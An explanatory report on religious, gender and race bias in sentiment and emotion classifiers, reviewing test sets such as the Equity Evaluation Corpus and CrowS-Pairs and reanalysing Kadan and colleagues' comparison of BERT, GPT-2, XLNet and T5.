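# Religious-Group Bias in Sentiment and Emotion Classifiers, and Why It Is Harder to Measure than Gender or Race Bias

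## What emotion classifiers measure and how bias in them is tested

Emotion classifiers are programs that label a text with the emotion it expresses, most often anger, fear, joy or sadness. Sentiment classifiers score a text as positive, negative or neutral. Both learn from text that people wrote, and can absorb its associations between groups of people and feelings. Researchers call a classifier biased if its output changes when only the group mentioned in a sentence changes, for example from a Christian to a Muslim or from a man to a woman. Most of this research concerns gender and race. Researchers began studying religion later and with far less test material, although the best-known comparison of the three, which used language models from 2018 to 2020, found the widest gaps for religion.

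Companies run sentiment and emotion classifiers on product reviews and customer feedback. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) also lists financial forecasting, hiring platforms and mental health diagnostics among the uses. Online platforms use sentiment scores in content moderation, where a skewed score could lead a moderator to remove a harmless post because it names a religion. A hiring tool with the same fault could mark down an applicant who mentions volunteering at a mosque. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) gives the example of a support line that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. The tests below measure scores rather than these possible harms, and how much a gap in scores matters depends on how an organisation uses them.

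### From a language model to an emotion label

Many emotion classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict words in a very large body of text. BERT, a widely used model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in words hidden from sentences. Such a model converts any sentence into a long list of numbers that captures much of its grammar and meaning. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of labelled text, then teaches the model to output emotions.

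Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, followed a typical recipe. They added a final layer with four outputs to each pretrained model, one output per emotion, and trained the network on labelled tweets. Their data came from SemEval-2018, a research competition on emotion in tweets, and held 10,030 examples, of which 8,566 served for training and 1,464 for validation. For each text the network computes four raw scores, $z_1$ to $z_4$. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities:

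$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and the four add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to give the correct label a higher probability. The trained classifier outputs the emotion with the highest probability, with that probability as its confidence score. For example, if a sentence gets 0.5 for anger, 0.2 for fear, 0.1 for joy and 0.2 for sadness, the classifier labels it anger with a confidence score of 0.5.

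A four-way softmax over emotions has no neutral option, so the classifier must assign one of the four even to a sentence that expresses no emotion, such as "I saw her in the market." The probabilities also sum to one, so anything that raises the probability of fear lowers that of at least one other emotion.

### Confidence is not emotional intensity

Kadan and colleagues call the confidence score the "intensity" of the predicted emotion, but *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), the report on an earlier competition, had already used the word for the degree of an emotion that a tweet's writer feels. People judged this intensity through best-worst scaling. As *You are an expert annotator* (2024) describes the method, annotators look at four tweets at a time and pick the ones that express a given emotion most and least intensely. Many such choices together yield a score for every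 tweet.

The SemEval-2018 tweets have human ratings of this kind. According to *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), each tweet in the version that Kadan and colleagues used has a grade from 0 to 3 for its emotion. A four-emotion classifier, however, is trained to predict only the emotion, not the grade.

A classifier can give a mild emotion a high probability and an intense one a much lower probability. A good intensity model should score "I am slightly annoyed" and "I am furious" far apart, but a classifier might give anger a probability of 0.98 in both cases because neither sentence leaves much doubt about the label. A message full of both grief and rage is intense, but its probability may split almost evenly between sadness and anger. The training data contain this sort of overlap because one tweet can appear under several emotions. So when the confidence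 score for joy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after a change of religious word, the classifier has moved probability from joy to other labels, not estimated that the person feels a third less joy.

The distinction also affects comparisons between studies. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested systems that predict intensity on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.03 on that scale is a difference in predicted intensity, so it isn't directly comparable to a gap of 0.03 in a confidence score.

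### The matched-pair test

The standard test for bias uses matched pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity term, the word that marks a person as belonging to a group. A researcher fills the gap in a template such as "The conversation with that ___ was irritating" once with "boy" and once with "girl", runs both sentences through the classifier and compares the outputs. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) say that if a model has no gender bias, the sentiment should not change when the gender does. If it changes systematically over many pairs, they conclude that the model is biased.

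A difference in output shows the causal effect of one attribute only if the two inputs differ in nothing else. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues would therefore not replace "boy" with "woman", which also changes age, or with "sister", which adds a family relationship. Proper names pose the same problem because a first name suggests gender, race, class and decade of birth at once.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues caution that a matched-pair test can find the bias it is designed to detect but cannot show that no other bias exists. The test also depends on the right answer being the same for both sentences, which is easy to accept for "my aunt" and "my uncle" but harder for some religious words.

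### Four measures of the gap

Researchers summarise the results from a set of matched pairs in several ways, and Kadan and colleagues use four. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $s_i^{(1)}$ and $s_i^{(2)}$ are the confidence scores for the sentences in pair $i$ that mention group 1 and group 2.

The parity ratio looks only at labels. For an emotion $e$, it divides one group's share of sentences with that label by the other group's share, with the larger share at the bottom:

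$$\text{parity ratio}(e) = \frac{P(\text{label} = e \mid \text{group with the smaller share})}{P(\text{label} = e \mid \text{group with the larger share})}$$

Kadan and colleagues measure bias with a ratio they call demographic parity. If a classifier labels 30 of 100 Christian sentences and 20 of the 100 matching Muslim sentences as joy, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. Equal treatment gives a ratio of 1, and they read anything below 0.8 as bias.

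The average difference looks only at scores. It is the mean absolute gap within a pair:

$$\text{average difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s_i^{(1)} - s_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Because the measure uses absolute values, a pair that favours Christians and a pair that favours Muslims both add to the total. It therefore shows how much a classifier's scores change when the group is swapped, but not which group they favour.

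The paired t-test keeps the sign. With $d_i = s_i^{(1)} - s_i^{(2)}$, mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{N}}$$

The p-value, calculated from $t$, is the probability of a mean gap at least this far from zero if the true mean gap were zero. The result is usually called significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A tiny gap can be significant if it is in the same direction in nearly every pair, while a classifier with large gaps in both directions may show no significant mean gap.

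The average confidence score, or ACS, serves to show which group scores higher. Its name is misleading, since it averages ratios of scores:

$$\text{ACS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{s_i^{(1)}}{s_i^{(2)}}\right)$$

A negative value indicates higher scores for group 1, a positive value higher scores for group 2, and a value near zero no overall lean.

One pair that Kadan and colleagues print as an illustration shows how the measures behave. Their classifier labelled "It is always the Christian people who think their films are the best" as joy with a confidence score of 0.996. With "Muslim" in place of "Christian" the label was still joy, but the score fell to 0.488. Taking Christians as group 1, this single pair gives

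$$|0.996 - 0.488| = 0.508 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{0.996}{0.488} = -1.041$$

The ACS is negative because the Christian sentence scored higher. Reversing the order of the groups gives an ACS of +0.510, so its size depends on which group comes first. The parity ratio does not reflect the difference between these two sentences because both received the same label. It does reflect the difference in another example from Kadan and colleagues, in which "Tasha fell in love with the Christian man's looks" was labeled joy and the Muslim version fear. They picked these sentences to make bias visible, and the gaps are not typical of their whole test set.

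### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad set the pattern for this kind of testing in 2018 with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 English sentences built from eleven short templates. Seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw him in the market". The researchers filled each template with 60 different people, which gives 60 sentences per neutral template. The emotion templates also use 20 emotion words, five for each of four emotions, which gives 1,200 sentences per emotion template.

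The corpus marks gender with first names and with ten pairs of noun phrases, such as "she" and "he", "this woman" and "this man", and "my sister" and "my brother". It marks race only with first names, never with the words "Black" or "white". Of these names, 20 are common among African Americans (Ebony, Latisha, Jamel, Darnell) and 20 are common among European Americans (Amanda, Heather, Adam, Frank).

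The tested systems came from SemEval-2018, where 50 teams made 219 submissions that predicted either the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness in a tweet or its valence, which is how positive it is. The teams ran their systems on the corpus without knowing its purpose. For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used paired t-tests to compare 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. Because they ran 438 of these tests, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/438, about 0.0001, to guard against chance findings.

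The table gives the number of submissions that scored one group significantly higher.

| Score predicted | Submissions | Female higher | Male higher | African American higher | European American higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

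Across all five tasks, 167 of the 219 submissions (76%) tended to give higher scores to one gender, and 186 (85%) to one race. Submissions tended to predict more anger, fear and sadness for African American names and more joy for European American names, which matches a familiar stereotype. The gender results were less uniform, and submissions were almost evenly split over which gender they scored higher on sadness.

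The average gap was small, below 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1 among systems with a significant bias, although the largest gap for a single pair reached 0.34. Race gaps were more common than gender gaps but smaller, around 0.01 on average. This may be partly because each race comparison averages over 20 names per group, which reduces the effect of any individual name and makes a small, consistent gap easier to detect, while most gender comparisons compare one phrase with another.

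Systems without a significant gender lean still changed their scores when the gender words changed. On the four emotion tasks, their average gap was 0.04 to 0.05, larger than in the systems with a significant lean, but the gaps went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of these systems also did poorly on ordinary tweets. A finding of "no significant bias" can therefore come from an erratic system as well as a fair one.

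Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the bias to its causes because they lacked details of what each team had used. They also tested a simple baseline that learned only from single words in the labelled tweets. It too showed some gender bias, so the labelled tweets must be one source. Its gaps on the race pairs varied by less than 0.002, which suggests that the race bias in other systems came largely from additional resources the teams used, such as word lists and models pretrained on other text.

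### Test sets after 2018, and the missing religion sentences

The Equity Evaluation Corpus has no sentences about religion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad planned to extend it to country names, professions, fields of study, and other races and genders, but not to religion.

Its successors in other languages did not test for religious bias either. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues adapted the templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They tested for gender bias in all four languages, and for bias against racial minorities or migrants in every language but Chinese. Their German set, for instance, contrasts a Turkish person with an unmarked "him" but does not mention Muslims. They found that sentiment classifiers built on pretrained language models were less biased overall than simple word-counting ones. When the identity term changed, the word-counting classifiers tended to jump between distant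 labels, while the pretrained ones made many small shifts.

Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, made four further versions in English, Spanish and Arabic. These contrast Anglo names with Latino or Arab names, which the study treats as markers of ethnicity. But the male Arab names, including Muhammad and Umar, also have a religious association, as they come from a psychological study of attitudes towards "Arab-Muslims". With Arab names, an English model built on BERT predicted higher intensities for all four emotions, including joy, whereas its Arabic counterpart predicted less anger and less fear. Tests using such names cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of religion.

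Bengali has a more direct test that is not based on the 2018 corpus. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) audited 13 publicly available Bengali sentiment tools with sentences that express Hindu or Muslim identity. Some sentences state the identity outright, and others imply it through names and kinship terms that differ between the two communities. The audit found that 30% of the tools were biased toward one identity and 38% toward the other.

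Another commonly used template set is the Bias Identification Test in Sentiments (BITS), from *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021). Venkit and Wilson modelled it on the Equity Evaluation Corpus and built it to study disability. It has ten templates, half of them neutral ("I have a ___ friend") and half with an emotion or event word ("My ___ friend made me feel alarmed"). The paper gives 1,126 sentences in its abstract but 1,560 for the disability part alone in its main text, and *Automated Ableism* (2023) describes a later version with 1,920. BITS also has small parts for gender and race, from which Kadan and colleagues took 120 sentences for each of three gender groups and 72 pairs for race, but it has no part for religion.

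More recently, to fill this gap, Kardkovács and colleagues had large language models write matched sentences for seven kinds of bias, including religion, with Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Sikh versions, and then removed invalid cases by hand. They tested 14 sentiment classifiers, chosen by number of downloads, on the sentences written by ChatGPT-3.5 and on older test sets. A classifier failed a test case if its scores for any two versions differed by more than 0.2. On the generated sentences, the classifiers failed 17% of the religion cases, 11% of the race cases and 6% of the gender cases. On CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotype sentences written by crowdworkers, they failed 12% of the religion cases and 13% of those for race and for gender. On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, they failed 7% of the race cases and 5% of the gender cases, and the paper reports no figure for religion.

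The same classifiers thus show much more bias on religion than on the other categories in one test set, and about the same amount in another. The counting rule may explain some of this difference. A generated religion case can have four versions and fails if any two disagree, while a gender case has only two versions, so only one pair can disagree. The rule cannot explain all of the difference, because the race cases drew on five groups and still failed less often than the religion cases.

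## The experiment that compared religion, gender and race in four language models

The best-known comparison of religion with gender and race is an experiment by Kadan and colleagues, released as the preprint *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* in 2023 and published in the *Natural Language Processing Journal* in 2024. They tested whether emotion classifiers built on four pretrained language models systematically treat some groups differently. The test sentences were about men, women and non-binary people, African Americans and European Americans, and Christians, Jews and Muslims.

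### Four models, one set of training tweets

The four models, BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5, date from 2018 to 2020. Kadan and colleagues chose them because other researchers had obtained good results with them in emotion detection and sentiment analysis. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, and OpenAI's GPT-2 to predict each next word from the words before it. XLNet also predicts one word at a time, but it was trained to do so in varying orders, so it can use context from both sides, as BERT does. Google's T5 was trained to turn an input text into an output text. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, XLNet on the same sources plus further text, and GPT-2 and T5 on two separate collections of web pages.

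The versions in the experiment have 24 layers and about 335 to 360 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 was already in use, but the researchers could not fine-tune it themselves because OpenAI had not made the model public.

Each model was trained on the same 8,566 SemEval-2018 tweets for 100 epochs, so any differences between the four classifiers must come from the pretrained models or from training details, such as a learning rate ten times higher for BERT. Fear was the most common label (2,641 tweets), followed by anger (2,089), sadness (1,930) and joy (1,906).

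The paper gives no accuracy figures and presents results for one trained version of each model. It therefore doesn't show how often the classifiers labelled ordinary tweets correctly, or how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

### The test sentences

Three test sets supplied the sentences, but only one of them covers religion.

| Category | Equity Evaluation Corpus | BITS | CrowS-Pairs, edited |
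|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1,400 pairs (male, female) | 120 sentences per group (male, female, non-binary) | 263 pairs (male, female) |
| Race | 2,800 pairs | 72 pairs | 566 pairs |
| Religion | none | none | 104 sentences per group (Christian, Jewish, Muslim) |

Kadan and colleagues used the Equity Evaluation Corpus but dropped its 240 sentences without an emotion word. That left 140 sentences for each person, which gave 1,400 gender pairs from the noun phrases and 2,800 race pairs from the names.

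CrowS-Pairs, which crowdworkers wrote, has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. Some of its pairs differ in more than the group. One contrasts "African American people are not very ambitious as a whole" with "European American people are very ambitious as a whole", which changes both the race and the word "not". The researchers checked the pairs by hand and edited them where necessary. They turned this one into two pairs, one with "not" in both sentences and one without it. They ended up with 104 sentences for each religion and compared the religions two at a time.

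Unlike the template sentences in the other two sets, the crowd-written sentences aren't labeled with a correct emotion, so a test on them can show that a classifier treats two religions differently, but not which output is closer to the truth.

### Results for religion

The table gives four values for each model, emotion and pair of religions, in this order: the parity ratio, the average difference in confidence score, the p-value, and the religion with the higher scores according to the ACS (C for Christian, M for Muslim, J for Jewish). Bold marks parity ratios below 0.8 and p-values below 0.05.

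| Model and emotion | Christian–Muslim | Christian–Jewish | Muslim–Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT anger | 0.923 / 0.076 / **0.038** / M | 0.923 / 0.078 / **0.042** / C | 1.000 / 0.100 / **0.0002** / M |
| BERT fear | 0.857 / 0.076 / **0.044** / M | 0.885 / 0.089 / 0.439 / C | 0.968 / 0.073 / **0.001** / M |
| BERT joy | **0.455** / 0.148 / **0.033** / C | **0.637** / 0.031 / 0.425 / C | **0.713** / 0.130 / **0.021** / J |
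| BERT sadness | **0.666** / 0.124 / 0.065 / C | **0.666** / 0.100 / 0.201 / C | 1.000 / 0.051 / 0.146 / J |
| GPT-2 anger | **0.600** / 0.059 / 0.580 / C | 0.867 / 0.048 / 0.788 / C | **0.692** / 0.021 / 0.626 / J |
| GPT-2 fear | 0.883 / 0.139 / **6.9×10⁻¹³** / M | 0.985 / 0.069 / 0.262 / C | 0.870 / 0.158 / **7×10⁻¹³** / M |
| GPT-2 joy | **0.545** / 0.114 / 0.110 / M | **0.600** / 0.100 / 0.944 / C | 0.909 / 0.089 / 0.069 / M |
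| GPT-2 sadness | **0.467** / 0.039 / 0.310 / C | 0.933 / 0.045 / 0.429 / J | **0.502** / 0.045 / 0.343 / J |
| XLNet anger | 0.825 / 0.115 / **0.008** / M | 0.869 / 0.083 / 0.842 / C | 0.950 / 0.110 / **0.001** / M |
| XLNet fear | 0.810 / 0.054 / 0.561 / C | 1.000 / 0.070 / 0.807 / C | 0.810 / 0.047 / 0.703 / M |
| XLNet joy | 0.856 / 0.027 / 0.357 / C | 1.000 / 0.077 / 0.410 / J | 0.857 / 0.086 / 0.397 / J |
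| XLNet sadness | **0.533** / 0.094 / **0.048** / C | 0.833 / 0.065 / 0.637 / J | **0.640** / 0.104 / **0.010** / J |
| T5 anger | 0.968 / 0.082 / 0.118 / C | 0.816 / 0.113 / 0.491 / J | **0.790** / 0.097 / **0.041** / J |
| T5 fear | **0.783** / 0.079 / 0.602 / C | 0.915 / 0.148 / **0.001** / C | **0.717** / 0.145 / **2.8×10⁻⁵** / M |
| T5 joy | **0.624** / 0.183 / 0.122 / C | **0.375** / 0.001 / 0.468 / J | **0.600** / 0.075 / 0.423 / J |
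| T5 sadness | **0.500** / 0.095 / 0.121 / C | 0.900 / 0.118 / 0.751 / C | **0.450** / 0.085 / **0.020** / J |

In the Christian–Muslim comparison, BERT's ratio for joy was 0.455, which means that it labelled one religion's sentences as joy less than half as often as the other's. Readers cannot tell from the ratio which religion received the label more often, and the paper does not give the counts behind it. The letter C means only that BERT's confidence scores were higher on average for the Christian sentences.

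It is also unclear which sentence pairs the last three values in each cell are based on. The paper's formulas average over "N sentence pairs", with no explanation of how the researchers sorted the pairs by emotion. The same wording appears in *Textual Affect* (Kadan, 2023), the doctoral thesis that contains the same experiment. Sentences with a correct emotion label could be sorted by that label, but the religion sentences have none, and the classifier may label the Christian version joy and the Muslim version fear. The figures for joy could then cover all pairs, only pairs in which both sentences were labeled joy, or pairs in which at least one was. The number of pairs used to calculate each p-value for religion is therefore unknown.

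Of the 48 parity ratios, 21 fall below the threshold of 0.8. Eight of these are for joy, eight for sadness, three for anger and two for fear. Most of the low ratios involve Muslim sentences, with nine in the Christian–Muslim comparison and eight in the Muslim–Jewish one. The other four are in the Christian–Jewish comparison.

The confidence scores follow a different pattern, with 17 of the 48 differences statistically significant and 15 of those involving Muslim sentences. Among the 15, Muslim sentences scored higher in all five results for fear and four of the five for anger, and lower in both results for joy and all three for sadness. The same Muslim sentences appear in two comparisons, so the 15 results are not independent.

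The clearest difference in scores is for fear in GPT-2, with p-values below 10⁻¹² in the comparisons with both Christian and Jewish sentences. Yet the corresponding parity ratios are 0.883 and 0.870, which Kadan and colleagues would not count as bias. They point out that a gap in scores is often too small to change the label.

The direction of the differences between religions sometimes varies by model. BERT and GPT-2 gave Muslim sentences higher fear scores than Christian ones. XLNet and T5 gave them slightly lower scores, but neither difference is significant. Three models gave Christian sentences higher joy scores than Muslim ones, while the difference for GPT-2 was in the opposite direction. All four gave Jewish sentences the lowest fear scores of the three religions, though sometimes by very little.

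### Gender and race on the same measures

The next table summarises the published results for all three categories. Each result is for one model, one emotion and one pair of groups.

| Category | Test set | Parity ratios | Ratios below 0.8 | Average differences | p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 0.953 to 1.000 | 0 of 16 | 0.002 to 0.039 | 12 of 16 |
| Gender | BITS | 0.866 to 1.000 | 0 of 48 | below 0.001 to 0.086 | 20 of 48 |
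| Gender | CrowS-Pairs | 0.765 to 1.000 | 2 of 16 | 0.039 to 0.086 | 4 of 16 |
| Race | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 0.933 to 1.000 | 0 of 16 | 0.005 to 0.101 | 9 of 16 |
| Race | BITS | 0.948 to 1.000 | 0 of 16 | below 0.001 to 0.067 | 4 of 16 |
| Race | CrowS-Pairs | 0.724 to 1.000 | 3 of 16 | 0.050 to 0.116 | 11 of 16 |
| Religion | CrowS-Pairs | 0.375 to 1.000 | 21 of 48 | 0.001 to 0.183 | 17 of 48 |

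The models' labels differ much more by religion than by gender or race. Only 2 of 80 parity ratios for gender fall below 0.8, both for T5 (anger 0.765, fear 0.778). For race, 3 of 48 do, all for BERT (fear 0.743, joy 0.797, sadness 0.724). The five largest average differences in the study also come from religion comparisons, led by T5's 0.183 for joy between Christian and Muslim sentences.

The p-values give a different ranking. Score differences were significant in 35% of the results for religion, 45% for gender and 50% for race. Some of the significant differences are tiny. The lowest p-value in the study, 4.5×10⁻²⁹, came from comparing GPT-2's sadness scores for men and women in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, where the average gap was 0.011, with men scoring higher.

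All five low ratios for gender and race come from the crowd-written sentences. Kadan and colleagues concluded from this that such sentences reveal bias better than templates do, perhaps because they are closer to real language. In BITS, by contrast, an explicit emotion word often determines the label regardless of whom the sentence is about, though the scores can still change a lot. One of the classifiers gave "The dinner with my man sibling was alarming" a fear score of 0.722, which rose to 0.993 when "queer" replaced "man".

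For race, the results only partly match those of Kiritchenko and Mohammad. On the crowd-written pairs, all four classifiers gave higher joy scores to sentences about European Americans, as in the 2018 study. Anger scores tended to be higher for African Americans in GPT-2, XLNet and T5, most clearly in T5. Most of the 2018 systems with a significant difference in fear predicted more of it for African American names, but all four of these classifiers gave slightly higher fear scores to European American names in the same corpus. The 2018 study measured emotion intensity and this one measured classifier confidence, which may explain part of the reversal.

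### How the researchers interpret the results

Kadan and colleagues conclude that religion shows more bias than gender and race in all four models. Their parity ratios support this, since each model has more ratios below 0.8 for religion than for gender or race. BERT has five for religion, three for race and none for gender. T5 has eight for religion and two for gender. GPT-2 has six and XLNet two, all for religion. Kadan and colleagues rank T5 as the most biased model overall, followed by BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. The results for religion vary widely between models, and XLNet falls below 0.8 only for sadness.

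The paper illustrates the bias with pairs of sentences in which only the religion changes. The classifier labeled "Christian saw certain signs from God in the stars" as joy, and the same sentence with "Muslim" as fear. It labeled "It was the bag of gold, the christian reflected on" as joy, but as sadness with "muslim". Neither sentence expresses an obvious emotion, but the classifier has no neutral label. In one of the race examples, the label for "She was white so her fighting skills were great" changed from joy to anger when "black" replaced "white".

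The researchers believe that the large religion gap may reflect the models' training text. In samples of that text, they had found emotion words more unevenly distributed across religious groups than across genders or races. This is a conjecture, because they did not retrain a model on altered text to see whether the gap would shrink. The thesis reports the same word counts and results but omits the sentence linking the size of the religion gap to the word counts.

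Kadan and colleagues also think the higher fear scores for Muslim sentences probably reflect Islamophobia in the training text. They note that this fits a 2021 study by Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou, which found that GPT-3 tended to associate Muslims with violence. The thesis also cites that study but does not mention Islamophobia. The evidence for the Islamophobia interpretation is strongest in GPT-2, whose graph Kadan and colleagues use to illustrate it, and weaker in BERT. In XLNet and T5, Muslim sentences did not score higher on fear than Christian ones.

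The interpretation also depends on whose fear the classifier has detected. The researchers take a high fear score for Muslims to mean that other people fear them, but a high score for European Americans to mean that white people are themselves afraid, for example of crime or of racially mixed neighbourhoods. An emotion classifier outputs only the word "fear", not who is afraid of whom, so the scores fit either reading for either group. The researchers chose between the readings using what they knew about stereotypes from other sources.

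### Limits that the researchers name

Kadan and colleagues state that whether they found bias, and how much, depends on their test sentences and measures. They apply this mainly to the cases where they found little or no bias, because the classifier may be biased in ways that the test could not detect. For non-binary people, for instance, they had only the short BITS sentences. They call for more crowd-written or real-world sentences, and for pairs with correct emotion labels.

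Labels for the emotion each sentence really expresses would allow a test called equal opportunity, which compares, for example, how often the classifier recognises joy in joyful sentences about each group. Nobody has labelled the CrowS-Pairs sentences this way. The paper also proposes comparing three groups at once instead of two.

The researchers describe their word counts as a simple first approach to finding the cause of the bias, and they plan to use causal methods to study how the training text affects the classifiers. They had no access to some of that text, and for GPT-2 and T5 they examined only a small part. They did not try to reduce the bias, but they suggest adding constraints during fine-tuning or correcting the outputs afterwards, since retraining on unbiased text would be expensive.

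The journal version also discusses models with billions of parameters, such as Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM and Flan-T5. Kadan and colleagues thought these models might have similar biases because they learned from similar sources. LLaMA's training text includes Wikipedia and the web collection used to train T5, and Flan-T5 is a variant of T5, the model with the most bias in their tests. The researchers left testing these larger models to future work.

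## How much of the religion gap comes from the test set and the statistics

Kadan and colleagues tested religion only on crowd-written sentences, while most of their results for gender and race come from templates, which revealed less bias. The larger gap for religion could therefore be partly due to the type of sentence. Their tables contain enough detail to check this and to calculate how many sentences each religion result is based on. The calculations in this section are original to this report and use the published values.

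### The three categories on crowd-written sentences

The table below leaves out the template sentences. Each row covers four models and four emotions, and the third column gives the mean of the published average differences.

| Comparison | Sentence pairs | Mean average difference | p below 0.05 | Parity ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 263 | 0.067 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
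| Race | 566 | 0.081 | 11 of 16 (69%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Religion, all comparisons | 104 each | 0.087 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| Christian–Muslim | 104 | 0.094 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Christian–Jewish | 104 | 0.077 | 2 of 16 (13%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Muslim–Jewish | 104 | 0.089 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

The choice of test set affects the average difference more than the choice of category does. The mean for gender is 0.016 on the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 0.067 on the crowd-written sentences, an increase of about 0.05. On the crowd-written sentences, the mean for religion is only 0.02 higher than the mean for gender. The mean for race rises from 0.039 to 0.081, just 0.006 below the mean for religion. Religion has a higher average difference than race in all four models, but never by more than 0.01.

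The ranking also depends on the measure. Religion leads narrowly on the average difference and by a wide margin on the parity ratio, while race has the largest share of significant results. The Christian–Jewish comparison doesn't stand out. Its average difference lies between those for gender and race, and it has four ratios below 0.8, compared with three for race. Religion looks different from the other categories mainly because of comparisons involving Muslim sentences.

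The number of sentence pairs has no systematic effect on the average difference, but an average over fewer pairs varies more from one test set to another. Religion has the fewest pairs, and it has both the highest and the lowest average difference on the crowd-written sentences (0.183 and 0.001, both for joy in T5).

A larger test set makes the same gap more statistically significant, because the t statistic grows with the square root of the number of pairs. Suppose one group scores 0.02 higher on average and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.12 across pairs. With 104 pairs, t is 1.7 and p is about 0.09, which is not significant. With 263 pairs, p is about 0.007, and with 566 pairs it is below 0.0001. The test for race was therefore much more sensitive than the test for religion, and the lower share of significant results for religion is not evidence that the bias is smaller.

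The parity ratio has the opposite problem. It always divides the smaller share by the larger, so random variation can only push it below 1, and the effect is larger when counts are small. If a classifier labels a tenth of one group's sentences as joy, that is about 10 sentences in the religion test, 26 in the gender test and 57 in the race test. The ratio then falls below 0.8 if the other group has 3 fewer joy labels for religion, 6 fewer for gender or 12 fewer for race.

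### The label counts behind the ratios

The paper doesn't report its label counts, but we can work them out from the parity ratios. Each religion has 104 sentences, so a parity ratio is one religion's count for an emotion divided by another's. Each model has twelve ratios (four emotions for each of three pairs of religions), and the four counts for each religion must add up to 104. The whole numbers below meet that requirement and reproduce every published ratio to within 0.002.

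| Model | Religion | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Christian | 24 | 54 | 11 | 15 |
| BERT | Muslim | 26 | 63 | 5 | 10 |
| BERT | Jewish | 26 | 61 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-2 | Christian | 15 | 68 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | Muslim | 9 | 77 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-2 | Jewish | 13 | 67 | 10 | 14 |
| XLNet | Christian | 33 | 34 | 7 | 30 |
| XLNet | Muslim | 40 | 42 | 6 | 16 |
| XLNet | Jewish | 38 | 34 | 7 | 25 |
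| T5 | Christian | 31 | 47 | 8 | 18 |
| T5 | Muslim | 30 | 60 | 5 | 9 |
| T5 | Jewish | 38 | 43 | 3 | 20 |

The totals also show which group received the label more often. BERT's Christian–Muslim ratio of 0.455 for joy fits 5 Muslim sentences and 11 Christian ones. If Muslim sentences had received the label more often, the smallest counts that fit all three joy ratios would be about 66 Muslim, 47 Jewish and 30 Christian sentences. That would leave 38 Muslim and 74 Christian sentences for the other three emotions, a ratio of 0.51. But none of BERT's ratios for those emotions is below 0.66, so Christian sentences must have received the joy label more often.

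The most striking ratios come from very few sentences. BERT's 0.455 reflects a difference of six. T5's 0.375 for joy between Christian and Jewish sentences, the lowest ratio in the study, reflects a difference of five (8 against 3). GPT-2 labelled 11 Muslim sentences as joy and only 6 Christian ones, so its joy ratio of 0.545 favours Muslims, although it looks like evidence of bias against them.

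Joy produces such extreme ratios because the classifiers rarely chose it. They labelled 5% to 9% of the religion sentences as joy, although 22% of the training tweets had that label. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah warn in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) that a ratio can exaggerate a gap when both scores are low and understate it when both are high. In BERT's results, for example, a gap of six sentences for joy gives a ratio of 0.455, which counts as bias, while a gap of nine sentences for fear (54 Christian, 63 Muslim) gives 0.857, which does not.

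### Could the gaps in labels be chance?

An exact paired test shows how much evidence a few changed labels provide. It ignores every pair in which both sentences are labelled joy or neither is, and looks only at pairs in which the label joy appears or disappears when the religion changes. If the classifier does not favour either religion, such changes should be equally likely in both directions, like the toss of a coin. For $n$ changed pairs, of which $c$ go in the less common direction, the two-sided p-value is

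$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

The formula applies unless the two directions are exactly tied. BERT's joy gap of six could come from six changes in one direction and none in the other (p = 0.03), or from seven against one (p = 0.07). At the other extreme, where no pair has joy in both versions, the split is 11 to 5 (p = 0.21). The published tables do not show which split occurred, so we cannot tell from them whether one of the study's most prominent results is significant.

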